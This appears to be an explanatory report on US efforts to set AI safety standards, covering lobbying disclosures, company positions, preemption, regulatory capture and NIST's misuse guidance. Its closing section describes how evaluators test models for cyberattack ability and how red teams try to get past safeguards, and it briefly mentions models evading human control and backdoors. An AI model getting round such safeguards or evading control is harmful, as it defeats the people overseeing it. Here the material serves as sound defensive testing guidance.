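# Lobbying and the federal effort to set AI safety standards in the United States

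## What counts as an AI safety standard and who can set one

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement or method for developing, testing or releasing an AI model. The United States has no binding federal standard for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its voluntary standards include guidance from federal agencies, developers' own safety policies and company pledges to the White House. Some states, including New York and California, have laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

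Congress has produced many proposals but no statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 4, three proposals on frontier models were under consideration. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

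### Four things called standards

The practical effect of an AI safety requirement depends on where it appears. For example, a requirement that developers test a new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it could appear in guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a text from a private committee, a company's own policy or a law.

| Form | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
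|---|---|---|---|
| Technical guidance | A federal agency, usually NIST | Nobody, unless the developer arranges it | Nothing |
| Consensus standard | A committee of a private standards body | The developer, or a certifier it pays | A lost certificate, or a customer's claim for breach of contract |
| Company commitment | The developer, alone or in talks with government | The developer, or an auditor it hires | Bad publicity, and possibly a federal case for deception |
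| Binding rule | Congress, or an agency acting under a statute | A government body, or an assessor it approves | A fine, a lawsuit or a blocked release |

NIST's best-known guidance on AI is its AI Risk Management Framework. Congress ordered it, and the U.S. Code describes it as "voluntary" and bars it from requiring particular technology products. A House task force concluded in 2024 that the framework "is not a standards document" because it sets only a theoretical baseline, FedScoop reported. Legislatures can still give such guidance legal force without NIST changing the text. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require federal agencies to use the framework. State legislatures already point companies toward it or toward ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations*.

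Consensus standards come from private bodies that follow a set procedure. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) lists five features of such a body: openness to interested parties, a balance of interests, due process, a route of appeal, and consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Showing that a product meets a standard is a separate step, called "conformity assessment". It can range from the supplier's own declaration to more demanding outside certification, so even with a very detailed cyberattack test, the developer might still judge whether its own model passes.

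Company commitments include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The company that wrote a policy can usually rewrite it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies objected in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Outside auditors can partly address this problem, and the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire them. But an auditor working under a voluntary commitment can only report a violation, such as a skipped cyberattack test, and punishing the company requires some other legal power.

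A binding rule provides that power. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the December proposals, would have government evaluators test models against government standards before deployment and would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release.

### Why agencies borrow private standards

Even if a statute authorized them to set AI safety standards, federal officials would probably draw on existing private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies when they carry out policy (see the notes to the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities*, 2024). An agency may make an exception if a private standard would conflict with other law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House.

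Circular A-119, which contains OMB's instructions for applying the Act, gives mostly practical reasons for the preference. The government avoids the cost of writing its own standards, draws on private expertise and reduces the burden of complying with its rules. Trade law also supports the preference, since it bars agencies from standards work that creates unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce.

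The Office of Management and Budget lets an agency depart from the preference for consensus standards when none exists or when one would serve the agency's purpose less well. If Congress ordered the Commerce Department to require cyberattack tests for AI, officials would look first for a suitable private test method and could write their own if they found none. If they adopted a private committee's standard by reference, its wording would become part of the regulation.

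Companies therefore have a reason to send engineers to standards committees years before any law exists. The circular says no single interest should dominate the decisions. It also warns agencies that fees and other barriers can keep small firms, public interest groups and the general public from taking part.

### Which models a rule covers

Lawmakers who want to regulate only frontier models can define them with a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the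 number of text units in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion units of text takes 9 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and just below the American one.

Compute thresholds are convenient because developers can estimate compute before they build anything, and the companies that run data centers may be able to confirm the amount, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). But compute is a weaker measure of danger, since better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations and the figure doesn't show how people will use the model. Developers also get better results from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that both have grown in importance relative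 to the initial training that early rules measured. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computing a model uses when it runs.

Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. The compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, the largest training run would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. The same paper notes that the regimes it examined rely on self-reported numbers from developers. The California report suggests using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

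A capability threshold covers a model once tests show that it can do a specified dangerous thing, such as finding an unknown software flaw and exploiting it without human help. This comes closer to measuring the abilities people worry about, but nobody can be sure whether the rule applies until the model exists, and somebody has to choose the test and the passing score. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, gives that choice to security officials and keeps the benchmarking process classified. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that secrecy may let officials widen or narrow the review without public notice.

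### What each federal body can do

NIST can measure, advise and convene. Its statute lists tasks such as developing test methods and supporting voluntary standards, but no power to fine a developer or hold back a product. For critical infrastructure cybersecurity, Congress also barred agencies from regulating companies based on information they give NIST. NIST can sign cooperative research agreements, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models with the developers' consent.

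Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has more power. It enforces export controls, so it can require a license before specified chips, software or technical data go abroad or reach a foreign national inside the country, and violators face penalties. Congress granted this power for national security and foreign policy, which makes it an awkward basis for a general rule on testing products sold in the United States. The department's telecommunications office, the NTIA, advises the President on policy and has no comparable power over AI developers.

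The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, has technical expertise in cyberattacks and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. These "national security systems" include federal systems for intelligence, military command and weapons (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). The June order makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", but does not let the director compel a developer to submit a model.

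The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies. It could restrict what those agencies run on their own networks, but it can only advise the companies that build AI models.

The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. If a developer falsely told customers that it had tested a model for cyberattack capability, the commission could sue for deception, and a settlement might require years of testing and outside checks. A case against a developer that had made no claims about testing would be harder, because the commission would have to argue that releasing an untested model was itself unfair, which requires evidence of substantial injury to consumers.

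The President can direct all these agencies by executive order except the Federal Trade Commission, whose independence is legally disputed. An executive order cannot by itself create a new duty for private companies, which takes a statute. Biden's 2023 order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order offers developers a voluntary framework for giving the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

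The government can influence AI companies beyond its formal powers, because a company that wants federal contracts or export licenses may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, called the order "voluntary in form" and stressed how extensive a system it sets up for reviewing models. By December, Hashim and colleagues thought that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

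Unlike the others, Congress can, within constitutional limits, require the cyberattack test, create a regulator, set penalties, pay for inspectors and decide whether federal law overrides state law.

### Floors and ceilings

That last power is preemption, by which federal law displaces state law. The CyberWire's *Policy Deep Dive* explains that it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Suppose a state requires developers to run the cyberattack test and give the results to its attorney general 30 days before release. Congress then passes a law that requires the test but lets developers keep the results private.

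If the federal law is a floor, the state rule stays in force, so developers must meet the federal minimum everywhere and still send their results to that state. If the law is a ceiling, the state rule no longer applies, and no state may require more than Congress did. A ceiling spares companies from following many different rules, but it also means a weak federal law can leave the public with less protection than before. For that reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argue for a floor.

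Both designs have been before Congress in 2026. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, whereas none of the three December proposals displaces stronger state laws. Many bills fall between the two designs. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, discussed one that would spare state laws "of general applicability" and those on activities after deployment. The invented testing rule would probably fit neither exception, because it applies only to AI and takes effect before release. The foundation also notes that only Congress can broadly preempt state laws. A President can send the Justice Department to challenge a state law in court but cannot cancel the law by order.

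### What lobbying reports show

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is the main source of public information on who tries to influence these decisions. The U.S. Code defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one "lobbying contact" and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official about legislation, regulations, executive orders or other federal policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, White House staff, and senior political appointees and military officers. The definition excludes most career civil servants.

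If a company opposes the cyberattack test, a meeting where its policy director argues against it to a senator's aide is a lobbying contact. A call to a career scientist at NIST is not a lobbying contact, and neither is a written comment in a public rulemaking, testimony to a congressional committee or service on a federal advisory committee. The hours spent on such work can still count as lobbying activity if it supports later contacts. Engineers who argue against the test on a private standards committee do not have to report anything, as long as they are not addressing covered officials.

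Companies with in-house lobbyists must register once their lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter, and outside firms must register once their quarterly lobbying income from a client exceeds $3,500. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) lists what goes into each quarterly report: the issues and bill numbers, the chambers and agencies contacted, the lobbyists' names, and a good-faith total rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers do not have to name the officials they contacted, state which side the company took, or report how much it spent on each bill. A report can therefore show that a developer spent $1 million and lobbied on a testing bill without showing whether it wanted the bill to pass.

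Lobbying totals are also easy to misread. A company includes its payments to outside lobbying firms in its own figure, and the firms report the same money as income, so adding the two counts it twice. The ordinary accounting method excludes the cost of placing advertisements that urge voters to contact their representatives. Some organizations may instead use tax-law definitions, which include grassroots and state lobbying, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the rest. Political contributions appear in a separate report filed twice a year.

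The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks a sample of lobbying filings each year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimates, from a sample of 101 quarterly reports, that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of all such reports. About 22 percent may have failed to properly disclose that a lobbyist once held a covered government post. The law does not require lobbyists to keep supporting records or GAO to look for people who should have registered but didn't.

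## Who lobbies on AI safety standards and what they ask for

Most lobbying on AI safety standards comes from the companies that the standards would cover and from their suppliers, investors and trade associations. A smaller set of nonprofits lobbies for binding rules. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reported that AI lobbyists in Washington are "overwhelmingly working for corporate interests".

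### Spending in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of POGO, a government watchdog group. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In 2025, Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*).

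The table compares the companies in the second quarter of 2026. Most of its figures for that quarter come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's comes from the advocacy group Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The earlier figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

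| Company | April to June 2026 | An earlier quarter, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $7.1 million (January to March 2026) |
| Google | $3.57 million | $2.9 million (January to March 2026) |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | $2.0 million (July to September 2025) |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $1.6 million (January to March 2026) |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $0.62 million (April to June 2025) |
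| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.0 million (January to March 2026) |

Analysts calculate these totals differently. Issue One reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $5.3 million in the second quarter, well above the Axios figure for Google, probably because Issue One includes more filings. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in that quarter, but the amounts in the table add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may have counted outside firms' fees twice.

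The AI specialists spent almost nothing on lobbying at first. Anthropic reported $100,000 for the first quarter of 2024, according to LegiList, a site that compiles the filings, so its quarterly spending grew almost twentyfold in a little over two years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, notes that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public and want a friendly reception in Washington. Even so, these sums are a small part of federal lobbying. All organizations together spent $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, and Meta's share was about half of 1 percent.

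Lobbying money pays for people who know Congress and the agencies. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first quarter (*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026). That is about one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. One of the lobbyists Anthropic added in early 2026 had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate, and another had just left a congressman's office.

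Election spending is much larger than lobbying spending. AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

### How much of the money concerns safety standards

Outsiders cannot tell how much companies spend on lobbying over AI safety standards. Anthropic's (2026) filing for the first quarter of 2026 reports a total of $1.56 million and lists 16 subjects, including "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards," export controls, energy, health care, defense procurement and a children's online safety bill. The filing doesn't divide the total by subject, so the amount spent on legislation and standards could be close to zero or close to the full $1.56 million.

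OpenAI discloses less. Its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 describes the company's lobbying on computer industry issues as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

Over 3,500 people lobbied on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). The consumer group searched filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "autonomous vehicles" and "data centers", so its count includes lobbyists seeking power lines for data centers. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* found that defense contractors increasingly mention AI when they lobby for existing weapons programs. For example, the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls mentioned AI in connection with unmanned vessels.

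Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026 they earned more than $53 million, 36 percent more than a year earlier, and more than 100 clients hired lobbyists for the first time (Oprysko, 2026, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*). Disputes over data centers and copyright, along with AI safety, drove much of that demand.

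### What the developers ask for

The companies' public statements show more about what they want than the filings do. In early 2025, the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and most of the large companies responded.

In its March 2025 comments, OpenAI proposed that the federal government shield AI developers from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with it through a single "front door", a remade US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year. The proposal was very different from what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate in May 2023, when he suggested a new agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

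By mid-2026 the government had delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model, something close to what Altman had warned against. Axios reports that OpenAI then posted its highest quarterly lobbying total.

In its comments on the Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to build up its own ability to test models for national security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and help AI companies secure their systems against theft. In July 2025 the company proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and test results, and would make it illegal to lie about them. Anthropic suggested exempting smaller companies, such as those with annual revenue under $100 million.

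In 2026 Anthropic listed AI safety standards among its main lobbying subjects, according to Axios. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that the company was pressing Congress for new "guardrails". This was a firmer stance on legislation than Anthropic took in 2024, when it asked California lawmakers to narrow a safety bill so that the state could act mainly after a catastrophe rather than before one.

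In 2025, Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It also opposed making developers liable for what users do with a model, arguing that a developer often cannot see or control that use. Under Google's approach, a company that built a model would usually not be liable if a customer used it in a cyberattack.

Meta's comments defended open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Safety standards affect these models differently because a company can monitor users of a model it runs on its own servers, or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on AI transparency, as well as child safety, privacy and energy.

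Microsoft endorsed licensing for highly capable models in 2023, around the same time as Altman. Nvidia, which sells chips to the developers, has concentrated on export rules. In January 2025 it attacked the Biden administration's plan to limit chip sales country by country. It spent $4.9 million on lobbying that year, seven times as much as in 2024, and the Trump administration reversed a ban on selling advanced chips to China.

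The large companies agree most on preemption. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reported that major AI companies and the Trump administration favor a federal standard over separate state rules. Anthropic also says it prefers a federal standard, but it opposed a 2025 proposal to freeze state laws for ten years without a federal safety rule to replace them.

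Outside audits have gained support since 2025. In the White House accord of September 2026, leading developers agreed to hire outside auditors. The commitment is still voluntary, but it is a bigger concession than the cooperation with government that OpenAI offered in 2025.

### Investors, trade associations and safety groups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants the government to punish harmful uses of AI but leave model development largely alone. In its 2025 comments, it asked for federal rather than state law to govern model development. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that the firm manages $90 billion and has become a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, found that an advocacy network to which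 a16z belongs paid a lobbying firm $10,000 in early 2026 to work on preemption. That payment is trivial, but a16z also has direct access to officials, so its influence would be easy to miss in a ranking by spending.

Trade associations speak for many companies at once, and can take positions that a member would rather not defend under its own name. Issue One found that TechNet spent $440,000 and NetChoice $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. LegiList ranks the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as the largest lobbying client on record, with $1.4 billion over the years in its data, though AI is a small part of the Chamber's work. The Chamber and NetChoice both supported the 2025 attempt to freeze state AI laws.

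Safety groups ask for legal duties on AI developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, led by a former congressman, wants minimum federal standards. Encode, which began as a youth organization, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a research nonprofit's advocacy arm, sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors every year, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

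Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another such group, the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an overstatement, since Anthropic has spent heavily on lobbying while asking for regulation, and POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. But he is right that the nonprofits have far less to spend than the companies.

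### Why they want it

Compliance costs explain some of these requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish safety frameworks, so a law requiring one would cost them little. A requirement to get approval before release could cost them a great deal. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, the company's models were unavailable while it negotiated. A developer concerned mainly with cost would therefore tend to accept disclosure rules and resist approval requirements and liability. OpenAI's and Google's positions in 2025 broadly fit that pattern.

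Companies also have good reason to avoid fifty sets of state rules. A developer releases one model nationwide, and two states could require different tests or set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But a company that worried only about inconsistency should accept a strict federal law that replaced the state ones. Support for the ten-year freeze suggests that its backers also want less regulation.

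Regulation can also help a large company against smaller rivals, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10 percent for a startup with $50 million. A revenue threshold like the one Anthropic proposed removes most of this advantage over startups. It helps a large open-weight developer less, since that developer might be unable to comply with a duty to monitor users or withdraw a model. The details of a proposal are therefore better evidence of whether a big company wants to hinder its rivals than its support for regulation alone.

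Nearly every company cites competition with China, including companies that disagree about chip exports. Nvidia argues that selling chips abroad keeps other countries dependent on American technology, while Anthropic argues that withholding them keeps China behind. In its 2025 comments, OpenAI cited the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek to argue for relief from state laws. Some of these executives surely believe what they say about China, but each company's conclusion also suits its business, so the argument is poor evidence of motive.

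Sincere concern about risk is easiest to see when a company gives something up for it. In early 2026 Anthropic fought the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and Trump administration officials accused it of being "woke". Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The dispute is some evidence that the company's safety talk is more than a sales tactic, although it concerned acceptable uses rather than testing standards, and a reputation for caution may help Anthropic recruit staff and win customers. Safety nonprofits have no model to sell, so concern is the simplest explanation for what they do, though their donors have priorities of their own.

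### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

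Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies come to steer regulation for their own benefit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says capture "need not be a corrupt" process and treats the danger as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize that they lack knowledge ask experts for help, and those experts often work for the dominant companies.

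Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a blog post a week later. He stressed the company's work with the Trump administration, including the Pentagon agreement, and said that Anthropic preferred a national standard but would not wait indefinitely for Congress. On startups, he pointed out that SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempts developers with annual revenue under $500 million from its strictest requirements.

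The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups, but Sacks's broader suspicion persisted. In September 2026 some members of Congress were accusing Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors, according to Earle. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". If Anthropic was trying to capture the federal government, it had little success, given the export controls and the quarrel with the Pentagon, though that doesn't prove it never tried.

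Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules or none. In 2026 the White House appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a16z's Marc Andreessen to an AI advisory council, according to Issue One, which objected that the appointments gave them direct influence over policy. Sacks's argument about self-interest applies to them too, because a company that gains from light regulation has as much reason to seek it as Anthropic has to seek rules that suit its own interests.

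### Research on channels of influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry affects American regulation. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some goals over others. They mentioned these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews that raised it, of 17 | What it means |
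|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials learn about the technology |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for the industry's leaders |
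| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage |

These numbers show which channels came to mind for a small sample of 17 experts, not how well any channel works. But most of the channels involve little or no reportable lobbying. A company that funds a university laboratory, or persuades officials that cyberattacks matter more than fraud, may affect a safety standard without increasing the lobbying spending it reports each quarter.

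For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposed rules related to AI. Removing short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

The researchers tested for "information capture", in which companies gain control by flooding officials with technical material. They found little support for the idea that comments alone give companies this control. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. However, a small cluster of organizations accounted for over half of all citations to a commenter's own work.

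The study measured what commenters supplied but did not test whether officials acted on it. It also left out private meetings, where a company can make its case without citing anything. In all 40 cases, an agency later published a response, so the sample misses requests that came to nothing.

Tran and colleagues review earlier research on federal rulemaking, which is divided on how much comments influence rules. Susan Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, because a record of having considered them helps in court. In another paper in the review, Yew and Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can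 steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies.

### How to tell whether lobbying changed an outcome

Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a final rule that matches a company's wishes does not prove that the company caused it. Officials may have already wanted the same thing, or an accident or an election may have changed their minds.

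A Senate draft might require developers to test a model for cyberattack capability before release, while the final bill lets them test it afterward. Evidence that a company influenced the change would start with dated drafts that show when the wording changed, and an earlier letter or proposed amendment in which the company asked for it. Distinctive phrases copied from the company's text would strengthen the case, as would emails or testimony from the staff who made the edit. The fate of the company's other requests also matters, because senators who rejected nine out of ten may have accepted the tenth on its merits.

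OpenAI's 2025 comments show how hard it is to tell whether lobbying shaped a policy. In March the company asked for a remade AI Safety Institute that would serve as the industry's front door to the government. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and called it the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. The result closely resembles the request, but the Trump administration had revoked Biden's AI order in January and had its own reasons to drop the word "safety" and court the industry. Commerce's earlier drafts, or an account from the officials who wrote the plan, would be needed to tell whether OpenAI's request influenced the change.

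## NIST and its AI safety center, 2023 to 2026

NIST publishes the federal government's most detailed guidance on AI safety, but developers don't have to follow it. Its center for testing frontier models began under President Biden and has since changed its name twice. The executive order that gave the center much of its early work has since been revoked.

### From the risk framework to CAISI

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It sorts an organization's work on AI risk into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out how a system could cause harm), measure (test for that harm) and manage (act on the results). A developer worried about cyberattacks could use the framework to decide which team should test for them, but it doesn't specify a particular test or the level of skill at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

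Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they were protecting it from theft and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds applied until the department set its own. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

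The order also required the department to write testing guidelines for "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. A model with those abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block them. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the administration announced in November 2023, took on the guidelines.

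President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, five days after the institute published the second draft of its main guidance. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

The center's name changed a second time after an order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to NIST's *Super intelligence*. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

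The center's mission has narrowed in some ways and grown in others. The institute's 2025 draft covered weapons and cyberattacks, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center now concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for back doors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and it represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The center kept testing models under Trump, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

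### What the misuse guidance asks of a developer

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. It sets seven objectives, which developers may meet however they consider appropriate.

Suppose a company is about to train a model that may be able to find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The company worries that a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, will use the model to attack hospitals.

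The first objective is to identify the risk before training starts. The developer studies comparable models already in use and uses their record to estimate what the new one will be able to do. It then writes a "threat profile", which covers the attackers, the steps they would need to complete, the steps the model would make easier and the resulting harm. A criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service would need separate profiles because they would use the same skill for different ends.

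The developer also estimates how much the model would add to the existing risk. In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes 20 percent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long as before, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the added risk is 0.25 times the baseline. If this kind of ransomware costs victims $4 billion a year, the model would add about $1 billion. The true figure could be lower, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or higher, because quicker attacks may attract more criminals.

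That method does not suit rare disasters, such as a worm that spreads by itself across the internet. For these, the institute suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm from 1 percent to 3 percent, it would add $200 million a year in expected damage.

The second objective is a plan that matches each dangerous ability with safeguards and explains how the company will decide whether to release the model. The company decides how much danger is acceptable, which the guidance calls its "risk tolerance." NIST sets no limit, so two developers could follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

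Safeguards on a company's servers are useless if someone steals the model, so the third objective is security. The developer hires people to try to break in, limits which employees can reach the trained parameters, and may require two people to approve access. This part of the guidance comes closest to a rule against building a model. Under it, a company that relies on secrecy to keep a model safe should develop it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

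The fourth objective is measurement. The institute recommends starting with automated tests that require few resources and can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, it recommends moving to more resource-intensive tests. In the ransomware case, evaluators could plant flaws in code and count how many the model finds. They could also build a simulated company network and see whether the model can break in, move between machines and avoid detection.

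Many evaluators use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. These puzzles are simpler than real software, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could attack a hospital. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails at puzzles experts solve quickly will probably also fail at real attacks that take those experts much longer.

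A low score means little, however, if the evaluators didn't try hard enough to get the model to perform well. They should give it the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, and keep improving its instructions until they can't raise its score further. They should also check that the answers weren't in its training data. A separate "red team" of testers then tries to get past the safeguards, with at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have.

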